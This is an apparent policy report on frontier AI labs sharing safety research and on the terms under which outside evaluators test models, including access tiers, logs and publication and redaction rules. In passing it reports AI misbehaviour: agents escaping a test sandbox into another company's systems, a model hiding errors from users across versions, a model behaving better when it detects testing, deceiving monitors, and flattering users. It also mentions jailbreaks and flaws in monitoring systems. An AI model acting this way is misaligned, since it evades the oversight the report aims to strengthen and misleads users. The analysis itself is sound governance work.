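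A leader could also share its capability research, which might slow the race. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs racing through a period in which AI increasingly automates AI research. The labs take 18 months to get through it, but would take 69 under a common rule on research. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan concedes that real releases come late, that labs keep some work private, and that foreign rivals read what they publish. A leader is also unlikely to volunteer, because it would be giving up its lead.

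Gan's figures suggest that safety work alone cannot make up for speed. Gan assumes a 75% probability of catastrophe when the labs race. Forcing every lab to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety lowers that to 53.6%, while the common rule on research lowers it to 4.1%. Both results depend heavily on the assumed 75%, but they support asking a recipient to accept some limit on speed in exchange for the leader's best methods.

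*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) examines a bargain of this sort, using the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as its precedent. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to seek them and receive help with civilian nuclear technology. In the paper's model, the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard stays out of the most dangerous part of the race. Cash would not work as well, because the leader would have no reason to keep paying once it was far enough ahead, and a laggard that foresaw this would refuse the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again if the leader stops sharing.

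When the prize for winning is large, the bargain works only if the gap between the leader and its rival is moderate, because a close rival would rather try to win and a distant one cannot threaten the leader. The bargain can survive imperfect monitoring, which is useful because outsiders can rarely see everything a laboratory does. For AI, the leader could share safety methods in instalments on a fixed schedule, each on the condition that the recipient tested its latest model before release. The nuclear precedent is also a warning, since some critics think civilian assistance helped spread weapons technology.

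### What developers have shared so far

Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI that appeared between January 2020 and March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. Using OpenAI's o3-mini, the researchers classified 1,178 of the papers, about one in eight, as research on safety and reliability. The universities produced 795 of these and the companies 383.

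The company papers had more influence than their number suggests. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were each cited far more for safety and reliability work than any of the six universities. Their research increasingly focused on alignment and on testing models before release. Only 4% of company papers, and 6% of academic ones, dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses, or errors that expose a company to lawsuits. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, and the pattern fits Olson's theory. Companies have reason to prefer alignment research, which improves their products, to careful studies of how those products mislead patients, which lawyers could use against them.

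A count of published papers cannot show what the companies found but did not publish. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), which sorted papers from three leading companies into 11 research areas, had the same limitation. An empty category may mean that the companies did no work in that area or that they did not publish it. Strauss and colleagues also left out system cards, where developers now report many of their safety findings. Someone negotiating with a leading developer should therefore ask for a list of its completed safety projects, with a reason for each one it has not published.

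In the early summer of 2025, two rivals, OpenAI and Anthropic, ran their in-house safety tests on each other's models, and both published the results that August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company used models the other had already released and reached them through an API, the interface software uses to send requests to a model. Each also relaxed some external safeguards so that the tests could run.

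OpenAI found that the Claude models followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On some factual tests, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes. Anthropic found that o3 behaved at least as well as its own models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more likely to help with simulated misuse. It also saw models from both companies flatter users who held mistaken or deluded beliefs.

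These models are now old, and their scores matter less than the arrangement. Each company learned about weaknesses that its own tests had missed or underrated, and neither had to hand over model weights. But the models were already on sale, so the results could not have delayed their release. The exchange was also fragile. In late July, before the results came out, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, alleging a breach of its terms, though it said it would still allow access for safety testing. Any agreement with a leading developer needs a written exception for safety testing, because access is most likely to be cut off during a commercial dispute.

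The two companies also had roughly equal amounts to offer each other. A clear leader would learn less from testing a trailing developer's model, so it would have less reason to open its own in return. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) presents joint safety research as a way to avoid a race to the bottom, but acknowledges that the labs are private companies competing for market share. A leader would probably be most interested in work that its own staff cannot easily do, such as a test by people who do not share their assumptions.

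Money and computing power can also come from outside the leader. In July 2025 UK AISI launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund that offered grants of up to £1 million each and access to Amazon cloud computing. Anthropic was among its partners. With a pooled fund like this, researchers don't depend on one company for their salaries, but they still need access to a frontier model to study, which the fund doesn't provide.

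### Researchers whom the leader did not choose

A leading developer that chooses which outside researchers get access to its models can exclude critics it finds inconvenient. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), a report supported by the Mozilla Foundation, reviewed the access that six developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, gave to outside researchers. It found that the developers decided who could join their access programmes, which let them favour research that matched their internal priorities or posed less of a commercial threat. The report describes access in mid-2024, but it is still a useful list of what can go wrong.

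Cost was the simplest obstacle, since a thorough test may need many thousands of requests to a model and a university group pays for each one. Some developers offered subsidised API access, and Harrington and Vermeulen wanted all of them to do so. But a company can use a subsidy to pressure researchers if it decides on renewal after reading their results. It would be safer for the leading developer to pay into a fund and let someone else award the credits.

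Researchers also need a version of the model that does not change. If a company alters the model or its filters between two studies and the results differ, the second team cannot tell whether the first team was wrong or the system had changed. Harrington and Vermeulen found that most developers did not give enough information about versions, and that the missing information included changes to the filters and other components around the model. A workable rule would require companies to give every version a permanent label, record changes to its filters, and keep it available to researchers for a fixed period after withdrawing it from sale.

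Structured access means controlled access to particular parts of a system, at a level that depends on the research. An ordinary API is enough for developing many evaluations and red-teaming methods, according to *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023). Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, needs the weights and architecture, but may not need the latest and most sensitive model. In 2024 researchers could often send prompts and fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples). They often could not get the base model (the version before the company trained it to be helpful) or the separate filters that screen the finished model's answers.

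One way around the security problem is to release a smaller model. *Position* (2025) proposes requiring frontier developers to publish "analog" models, which are small models distilled from their large ones, meaning trained to imitate them. It estimates the cost at about $93,000, or around 0.1% of a frontier training budget, so cost is a weak reason to refuse. It is less clear whether a small model has the same faults as the large one. A researcher could use the small model to develop a method cheaply, but someone would still have to test that method on the original.

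Some of the most useful material is outside the model, in records of how deployed systems behave. Strauss and colleagues want researchers to have access to these records, since only the companies now see how answers vary across users, which safeguards fail and how often. The records contain private conversations, and the companies may fear that disclosure will expose them to lawsuits. Harrington and Vermeulen point to the European Union's Digital Services Act, which created a procedure for researchers to request data from very large online platforms. They recommend that policymakers set up an independently run access scheme for AI models, under which the developer would no longer decide who gets access.

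A researcher with a paid account and a stable model may still be breaking the rules by testing it, because companies forbid users to seek dangerous answers, and red-teamers do just that. A safe harbour addresses this by promising not to sue or ban people who test in good faith. Harrington and Vermeulen judged that the existing promises may be too weak to stop legal risk from deterring research. They also found that few developers had adequate appeals and that developers could suspend researchers' accounts under the ordinary terms of service, so a researcher protected from lawsuits could still lose access in the middle of a study.

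Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes a workshop where Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, which works on security research law, argued that legal protection written for software security must also explicitly cover research on bias, discrimination and harmful outputs. Otherwise, the law might protect a researcher who makes a model reveal private data but not one who shows that it treats job applicants differently by race.

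Researchers who find a flaw need to know whom to tell. Software security has established routines for this, but Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, told the same workshop that AI did not. If hundreds of businesses use a flawed model through an API, it is unclear whether the researcher should tell only the developer or those businesses as well. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, presented a scheme called coordinated flaw disclosure. It includes fuller documentation of what a model is for, automated checks of reported flaws, and an adjudication process for disputes about whether something is a flaw. Adjudication matters more for AI than for ordinary software because people can usually agree that a program has leaked a password but may not agree that an answer was manipulative.

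When one developer clearly leads, researchers who find a flaw in its model should also report it to a coordinator who can warn other developers, because rival models trained with similar methods may have the same weakness. The coordinator could send a working jailbreak to the affected developers, give them until a set date to fix the flaw, and then allow publication.

Companies have since adopted some of these ideas. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of GPT-5's biology safeguards, but participants had to apply and sign a confidentiality agreement, so the public cannot read what they found. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, goes further. Companies that sign its safety chapter, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, commit to giving independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models for research on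 severe risks. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow stated conditions, whether through legal action or technical measures such as bans.

Under the code, the company assesses applications against its own published criteria. A leader could meet that requirement and still admit mainly researchers it is comfortable with. It could also decide that a troublesome researcher had broken the conditions. Under the strongest safe harbour, an outside panel would have to decide both applications and alleged breaches within days rather than months, and the researcher's account would stay open until the panel had ruled, unless the testing posed an immediate danger.

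## Setting how deeply outside evaluators may look

A researcher whose account stays open can study the model that a leading developer sells. An evaluator needs to see more than that to judge whether a model is safe to train further, use inside the company, or release. Its contract with the developer must specify which versions of the model it may test, what it may see inside them, which company records it may read, how long it has, and where it works. A developer can grant broad access on one of these points and undo most of the benefit by restricting another. For example, an evaluator may learn less from three days with a model's full internals than from a month with its ordinary answers.

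### Which models, and at what stage of training

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. Its main example is a July 2026 incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) left the closed environment of a cybersecurity exercise and got into Hugging Face's systems. The problem arose much earlier in development than outsiders normally see a model, so testing the final checkpoint could not have caught it.

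Apollo also gives more general reasons. A company often uses a new model internally long before releasing it, and a model with the wrong goals could do damage during that time, for example by corrupting the training of its successor. Even an excellent final test would come too late to prevent that damage. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of the model and how staff respond to alarms. Finally, a model may notice that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

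Testing every checkpoint would be wasteful, since early ones can do very little. UK AISI suggests testing when there is reason to think risk has risen, for example when a model in training beats the previous best on general tests, when a developer adds a new tool or a major update, or when outside research shows users how to get more out of an existing model. For a clear leader, nearly every large training run would meet the first condition, because the previous best would be its own last model.

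Whoever picks the checkpoints for evaluation can leave out the worrying ones. Apollo's November 2026 agreement with OpenAI allows it to examine only the models, periods and questions the two have agreed on, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Under a safer rule, the developer would list every model in internal use and every large training run, and the evaluator would choose which to examine.

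### What an evaluator may see inside a model

An evaluator with black-box access sends requests to a model and sees only its outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals or its written reasoning. White-box access opens the model in full, including its weights and its activations, which are the numbers that pass through the network as it works. It usually lets the evaluator fine-tune the model as well. (Usage varies a little. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, treat visible reasoning as something that can come with black-box access.)

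An evaluator can learn a lot without seeing a model's internals if the developer switches off some safeguards. A model that refuses to discuss a pathogen may still contain detailed knowledge of it, which evaluators could find only by testing a version without refusals. For an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave METR (2026) the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought. Grey-box access can add the probability the model assigned to each possible next word, which gives steadier measurements than sampled answers alone. Charnock and colleagues also cite evidence that evaluators who can see activations attack a model more effectively than those who can only query it.

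Behavioural tests alone cannot verify some safety claims. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) points out that every evaluation assumes that a model's behaviour under test is informative about its behaviour in use. It cites a case from Apollo's work in which Claude 3.7 correctly recognised a test and decided against misbehaving. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, more tests that it recognises cannot distinguish it from a model that behaves well everywhere.

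Apollo Research (2026) concludes that evaluators need deeper access, including white-box access, because signs of the difference may be visible inside the model. This is a reasonable argument for granting that access, but a weaker reason to expect that evaluators will find such signs. They would still have to interpret what they see, and interpretability methods are immature.

Other safety claims are about the past. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes in full four claims that Apollo is assessing at OpenAI. One is that training did not give models an incentive for subversion, meaning attempts to undermine the company's control over them. Another is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Testing a model's current behavior can't settle either claim, so an evaluator would have to see what the training rewarded and what the model did while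 staff were using it.

### Documents and logs

Training records can show behaviour that a final test would probably miss. OpenAI has reported that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for later versions to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

Logs also help because there are so many of them. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 runs, where a run is one complete task. If every run carries the same chance *p*, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in *n* runs is

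1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

An evaluator has about a 9.5% chance of seeing the behaviour if it sends the model 1,000 black-box queries, and about a 99.3% chance if it reads the logs of 50,000 runs. The other rows of the table change one assumption at a time.

| What the evaluator does | Chance of finding the behaviour |
|---|---|
| 1,000 black-box queries | 9.5% |
| 1,000 queries to a model that misbehaves a tenth as often under test | 1.0% |
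| 1,000 queries after better methods make the behaviour ten times as frequent | 63.2% |
| 50,000 logged runs | 99.3% |
| 50,000 logged runs, when the reader notices only one case in ten | 39.3% |

If the evaluator runs 1,000 queries without seeing a particular fault, it can conclude with 95% confidence only that the fault occurs less often than about once in 330 runs. That is not very reassuring for a model that completes a million tasks a day, because a fault that occurs once in 10,000 runs would probably be missed in testing but occur about 100 times a day in use.

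The 99.3% figure also depends on the logs covering the kind of work in which the behaviour occurs. If the behaviour appears only when agents write code unsupervised overnight, 50,000 logs of customer emails will not contain it. The evaluator should therefore draw the sample itself, from a full index of the logs.

Reading 50,000 logs at two minutes each would also take one person more than 40 working weeks, or a team of six about seven weeks. In practice, evaluators will use AI for most of the reading. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident did so, and their report acknowledged that AI agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). If the AI reader misses nine cases in ten, the larger sample loses most of its advantage. An evaluator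 can estimate the miss rate by planting known examples among the logs.

Documents can cover what logs cannot, such as why a company judged a risk acceptable. In a 2025 pilot, Anthropic gave METR existing internal materials, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees. When METR later reviewed a report on the risks of automated AI research, it received a version containing five passages that were not in the public one. It also saw a draft of an internal review and the answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. A reviewer with these documents can check whether the company's conclusion follows from its evidence, but still depends on the company for that evidence unless it can also run tests or look at the logs.

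Sometimes reviewing the developer's experiment is more useful than repeating it. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI trained the model to be as dangerous as it could make it, to see how much harm a criminal might do with it. Few outside organisations have the equipment for such an experiment, so OpenAI spent several weeks sharing its methods and results with outside assessors, whose recommendations changed the final procedure. OpenAI describes the exercise in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) and says it published its reasons for the recommendations it rejected.

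### How long, and on whose premises

Charnock and colleagues found that some evaluators get no access before release, some less than a week, and some more than 20 working days. Apollo and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. With more time, evaluators can design tests for the particular model, find out why a test failed, and run it again. This reduces false alarms as well as missed dangers, so the developer benefits too. But a long evaluation takes up staff time and may delay a release.

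Even a thorough evaluation goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep adjusting their models and the software around them. They want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions change. They would combine periodic deep reviews of what changes slowly, such as governance, with automatic monitoring of what changes quickly and a new review after any major release or serious incident.

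An evaluator can work remotely, through an API with extra functions, or on the developer's premises. Remote access is cheaper and gives the evaluator more freedom, but Tlaie and Farrell (2025) stress that it needs safeguards for both the evaluator and the developer's data. Developers have so far preferred to keep their most sensitive material on site. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to review OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. Both had escorts and used OpenAI devices that never left the building, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

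The two researchers saw internal code and documentation and spoke to some technical staff. They found several new weaknesses in the monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. Similarly, UK AISI found a jailbreak in GPT-5.5 but had not verified the fix OpenAI reported. A contract should therefore include a return visit, with enough access to test the repaired system.

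Evaluators who work on the developer's machines also risk exposing their own secrets. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that evaluators need to protect their test questions above all, because a developer could spoil them by training on them. OpenAI has offered some evaluators "zero-data retention", under which it keeps no record of what they send to the model. Embedded evaluators should ask for the same protection for their searches, which would otherwise show the developer which problems they suspect.

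### Two scales: access and assurance

The European Union's code of practice requires companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. It allows this to mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes, without specifying what any of these would involve. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels to supply the missing detail.

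| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be enough | Matching term in the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little systemic risk | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in capability | "The state of the art" |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the evaluation | "More innovative" |

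"Information" here includes training data, internal test results and details of the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues matched the three levels to the EU code using their own interpretation, and they expect the standards to change. On their reading, "best practice" is the lowest level, so a leader could offer evaluators little more than an ordinary customer gets and still claim to follow it. A negotiator would do better to name the level or list the items than to rely on the code's wording.

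Brundage and colleagues' scale measures how much confidence a reader can place in an audit's conclusions. It has four AI Assurance Levels:

- AAL-1 corresponds to the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about the properties of a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI.
- AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a wider look at risks across the company. It is their near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art.
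- AAL-3 would have auditors take still fewer assumptions for granted as they examine the company's systems, processes and risks. It is not yet feasible, technically or organisationally.
- AAL-4, which is not feasible yet either, would allow auditors to rule out deception by the company on any matter large enough to affect their conclusions.

The AL scale describes what an evaluator receives when it tests one model for dangerous capabilities. The AAL scale describes what outsiders may conclude about a company, including its computer security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. A high score on one does not guarantee a high score on the other. An evaluator with all of a model's weights might still not know whether thieves could steal the model or whether staff had ignored an alarm. An auditor might read every board paper and interview dozens of employees but miss a dangerous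 capability because it never tested the model properly.

AAL-2 seems the least that weaker parties should ask of a clear leader, because they would have no comparable company to check its statements against. They should also press for research on the two higher levels. Brundage and colleagues want the companies closest to the frontier to take part in early trials of those levels.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI let evaluators see

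Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the three tiers of access that Anthropic announced in October 2026. The following month, OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators: Apollo, METR, Transluce (a non-profit that studies model behaviour) and Goodfire (an interpretability company).

| Evaluator | What it can see | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
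| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | Material for a narrow review, in SecureBio's case of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report | One defined subject |
| Anthropic, second tier | More information than in the first tier | Less than employee-like access |
| Anthropic, top tier (METR, six staff) | Internal systems and tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk teams, on company laptops and with office space | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
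| OpenAI, Apollo (six staff, four months) | Selected released and unreleased models, intermediate checkpoints, relevant code and training data, training runs with reasoning and rewards, monitoring records | Only agreed claims, models and periods, and OpenAI may withhold material for security, technical or intellectual-property reasons |
| OpenAI, Goodfire | Model internals during training, through its own interpretability tools | Published terms promise "deep access" without defining it |
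| OpenAI, METR | Checkpoints, training and test runs, and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever scores well | One training run at first, with a second assessment, of monitoring, still under discussion |
| OpenAI, Transluce (six weeks) | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with raw reasoning, plus selected alignment tests, many transcripts and safety documents | OpenAI decides on any request for more |

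At Anthropic's top tier, METR can see what a risk researcher on the staff can see, apart from a short list of exclusions, while OpenAI's evaluators can see only what is on a list. The difference matters most when an evaluator finds something unexpected. METR can usually follow it up immediately, but Transluce would have to ask OpenAI for permission. Transluce can report publicly what it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

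METR has more freedom at OpenAI than the table suggests, because it can set its own priorities within the chosen training run. But Mother Jones reports that in October METR proposed access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying the same questions, and that OpenAI acknowledged granting less. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Such messages are often where staff first mention that something looks wrong. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

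Anthropic's exclusions also limit what METR can evaluate. Without customer data, METR cannot look for rare failures in the product's everyday use, which would provide the most runs. Without the architecture, it may be unable to use some interpretability methods, so even the top tier probably falls short of AL3. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares its scheme to banking supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. Unlike those examiners, whom a bank cannot send away, METR is there because Anthropic invited it.

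Goodfire is an example of how much the two scales can differ. It may see more of the models' internals than any of the other three, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Its work could make OpenAI's models safer while giving the public little assurance about them.

### Leaks, costs and evaluators who also work for rivals

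Developers' first objection is that outsiders may leak what they see. Charnock and colleagues think this unlikely but describe several ways it could happen. An evaluator could work out parts of a model's architecture from the probabilities the model assigns to words. An evaluator that could fine-tune the model and study its filters would learn how to defeat them, and a malicious one could plan a cyberattack using a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. Withholding all sensitive material is a poor solution because information that a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks, as a person familiar with past dealings between evaluators and labs told Reuters.

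Attackers also target evaluators. METR had two notable security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later they systematically probed METR's publicly accessible infrastructure. METR believes nobody reached sensitive information in either case.

Under structured access, an evaluator can request activations or a fine-tuning run from the developer's servers without holding the weights, which limits what a thief could take from the evaluator. Charnock and colleagues add safeguards from other industries: temporary accounts that expire automatically, permissions that cover only what each person needs, a log of every file an evaluator opens, and reading rooms for the most sensitive papers. A secure enclave, a protected computing environment where an evaluator can analyse data without copying it, would go further. But such tools are still awkward to use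 with large models, and some require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

An evaluator can also keep most of what it learns to itself. Apollo Research suggests that a third party could examine sensitive internals and report only its conclusion. This would protect the developer's secrets, but readers would have to trust the evaluator's judgement, so the arrangement makes more sense for a few trade secrets than for all the evidence.

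A more modest objection is that outside evaluations take staff time. Employees have to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise visitors, and those who know how to do this may be the ones the company can least spare. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and using standard terms so that the parties do not negotiate everything from scratch. A leader with one standing team of embedded evaluators might also spend less time on this than one that admitted a new group before every release.

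The Frontier Model Forum, speaking for the industry, says outside assessments can complement a company's own safety work but cannot replace it, because internal teams know their systems best. It considers outside assessments particularly valuable when a model approaches a dangerous threshold or when a company relies on a new safeguard. Apollo agrees that developers know their own training runs better than outsiders do. Both points are reasons to let evaluators talk to the people who did the work, not to keep evaluators out.

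The hardest objection concerns evaluators who also work for rivals. METR now has people inside Anthropic and an agreement to study OpenAI's largest training run. Even an honest researcher who learns at one company that a method works may find it hard to forget that at the next. Reuters reported in October that companies have worried that embedded staff could take proprietary information to competitors.

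But an evaluator that serves only one developer cannot compare it with others, and depends on it for work. Apollo argues that detecting deceptive models takes specialist skills that no single developer has much commercial reason to build, so it is efficient for one organisation to develop them and serve several companies. A workable compromise is to separate staff within the evaluator. Those who see one developer's internals would not work on a competitor's for an agreed period, and would share only general methods and conclusions with colleagues. If one developer were far ahead, its secrets would be worth more to every rival. That might justify a longer separation, but not an evaluator that works only for the leader.

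## Writing the rules on publication, redaction and staff contact

An evaluator with deep access to a leading developer is of little use to the weaker parties if its contract stops it from telling them what it found. In October 2026 Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), there were no standards yet for how embedded evaluators should report their findings. Each evaluator therefore has to negotiate its own terms.

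### Two texts to start from

Conrad Stosz of Transluce chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, which NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes as an industry group. Its members wrote AEF-1, a standard for independent assessments of AI models. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that helped to write the standard, explains how it applies each of the five main parts:

- Access and resources: SecureBio asks for a model close to the version that will go on sale, and for another without safety filters. It tells readers if its access was too limited.
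- Conflicts of interest: No payment may depend on the results, and SecureBio discloses any funding.
- Analytic autonomy: SecureBio chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and wording. The developer sees the report in advance and can point out confidential business information.
- Transparent methods and results: The report lists the tests, the settings, the model versions and the period of access.
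- Sensitive information: SecureBio withholds hazardous details and protected intellectual property, and says whether the omissions materially affect its conclusions. Developers may not redact results to hide poor performance or unfavourable findings.

A negotiator should first copy the standard's ban on hiding unfavourable findings. But the standard binds only the evaluators that adopt it, so a developer can still ask for other terms or choose another evaluator.

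SecureBio applies AEF-1 mainly to tests of a model, while METR's proposals of 14 October 2026 are for investigations inside a company. Reuters reported that METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. According to Mother Jones, one proposal is a method for assessing the worst plausible outcomes of a developer's AI agents, and OpenAI has adopted it only in part. Someone drafting a contract could take the rules for the report from AEF-1 and the rules on interviews and publication timing from METR.

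### What Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to

The three sets of terms below differ most in who decides whether a report is published and in what the evaluator may do with information from staff. The details come from Reuters and Infobae for Anthropic, and from Mowshowitz, who quotes Apollo's announcement, UA.News and NPR for OpenAI.

| Term | Anthropic's lowest tier (SecureBio) | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
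|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Only with Anthropic's approval | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports, after OpenAI has requested redactions |
| What the developer may remove | Anything, in effect, since it can refuse approval | Information in narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| What the evaluator may say about redactions | Depends on approval, like the rest of the report | That they happened, and whether it thinks they were justified | How they affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |
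| Contact with staff | No employee-like access | Staff may talk to METR much as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, except on excluded subjects | Staff whom OpenAI has approved, though Apollo may suggest others |
| Use of what staff say | Depends on approval | Subject to the same narrow redactions | Only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |

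Evaluators in Anthropic's middle tier can publish on much the same terms as METR.

SecureBio's position in the lowest tier is awkward because its published practices promise readers that no developer can use redactions to hide an unfavourable finding, yet Anthropic could block the whole report. Anthropic has not necessarily used that power, and SecureBio did publish a pilot review of the company's previous risk report.

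Different terms also make reports harder to compare. Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, objects that OpenAI can dictate different conditions to each assessor. Some variation makes sense because the evaluators do different work. But a developer with a clear lead could make evaluators compete by giving the best access to whichever accepted the weakest publication rights. This would be harder if all evaluators refused terms below a shared minimum.

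### Approval or notice before publication

An approval clause lets the developer decide whether the report is published. This gives trade secrets the most protection and may persuade a developer to admit an evaluator it does not know well. It also lets the developer withhold a bad result, perhaps without outsiders learning that an evaluation took place.

The evaluator may also soften its findings to get better terms later. Anthropic told Reuters that it would consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights after the current review. A company can reasonably start with narrow access to see how an evaluator handles secrets. To remove the temptation to please the company, the contract should state in advance the conditions for expanding access and publication rights. These could be secure data handling and a low rate of factual errors, and would not depend on how favourable the report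 was.

Under a notice clause, the evaluator sends the developer a draft and publishes after a fixed period. The developer can correct mistakes and point out secrets, but it cannot stop the report. Publishing without notice would give the evaluator slightly more independence at a much greater risk, since nobody could take back a working attack or a trade secret once it was online. For a leading developer's unreleased model, a notice clause seems the right choice.

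A notice clause should also cover what the developer says about the evaluation. A company can quote one reassuring sentence from a long report in its system card and leave out the rest. Where public disclosure is appropriate, SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's so that readers see its findings in context. The contract could allow the evaluator to publish its own version as soon as the developer cites the evaluation anywhere.

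### Deciding what a developer may redact

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping some safety information private: malicious actors could use it, or it is commercially sensitive, as with details of computing power or training. The first reason is usually easy to test, but the second could cover nearly anything, including how much computing power a company uses to automate its own research, which other governments may badly want to know.

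A contract therefore needs a closed list of categories, with a test and preferably an end date for each. It might include:

- instructions that would help someone cause serious harm
- security weaknesses, until the developer has fixed them or a set period has passed
- named trade secrets, until the developer publishes them or a competitor does
- customers' personal data
- confidential legal advice

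The developer should not decide alone what belongs in a category. SecureBio decides whether biological information is too hazardous to publish by checking it against an existing list of material that models should refuse to discuss, or by consulting people from universities, civil society and government. An evaluator could do the same for information about cyberattacks.

Apollo's terms at OpenAI restrict the reasons for redaction better than they restrict what can be redacted. OpenAI may not remove something merely because it looks bad, but it may ask Apollo to remove evidence that supports a conclusion. Apollo might then have to report that training rewarded a model for deceiving its monitors without showing the examples behind that finding, and readers would have to take Apollo's word for it.

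Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that researchers cannot develop safety standards if they have to rely on an evaluator's opaque judgement. Such a judgement might be enough in a mature field, but she argues that the study of how humans might lose control of AI is not mature. Researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. When a company reports good results on alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether training just taught the model to do well on them.

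A leading developer could fairly remove a reward formula to avoid showing rivals how it trains its models, but that concern seldom justifies removing every example of what the model did. METR tries to mark where in its reviews non-public evidence informed a conclusion, which at least shows readers where they have to trust METR. The contract could also let a second evaluator, chosen from an agreed list, inspect any evidence the developer has removed and state whether it supports the conclusion.

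### Disclosing and disputing redactions

Readers can allow for missing information only if they know it is missing. Reuters reported that in the summer 2026 pilot at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research could not independently disclose the company's redactions to their public summary. METR's terms at Anthropic are much stronger, because METR can say publicly that it thinks a redaction was unjustified, as long as it does not reveal what was redacted.

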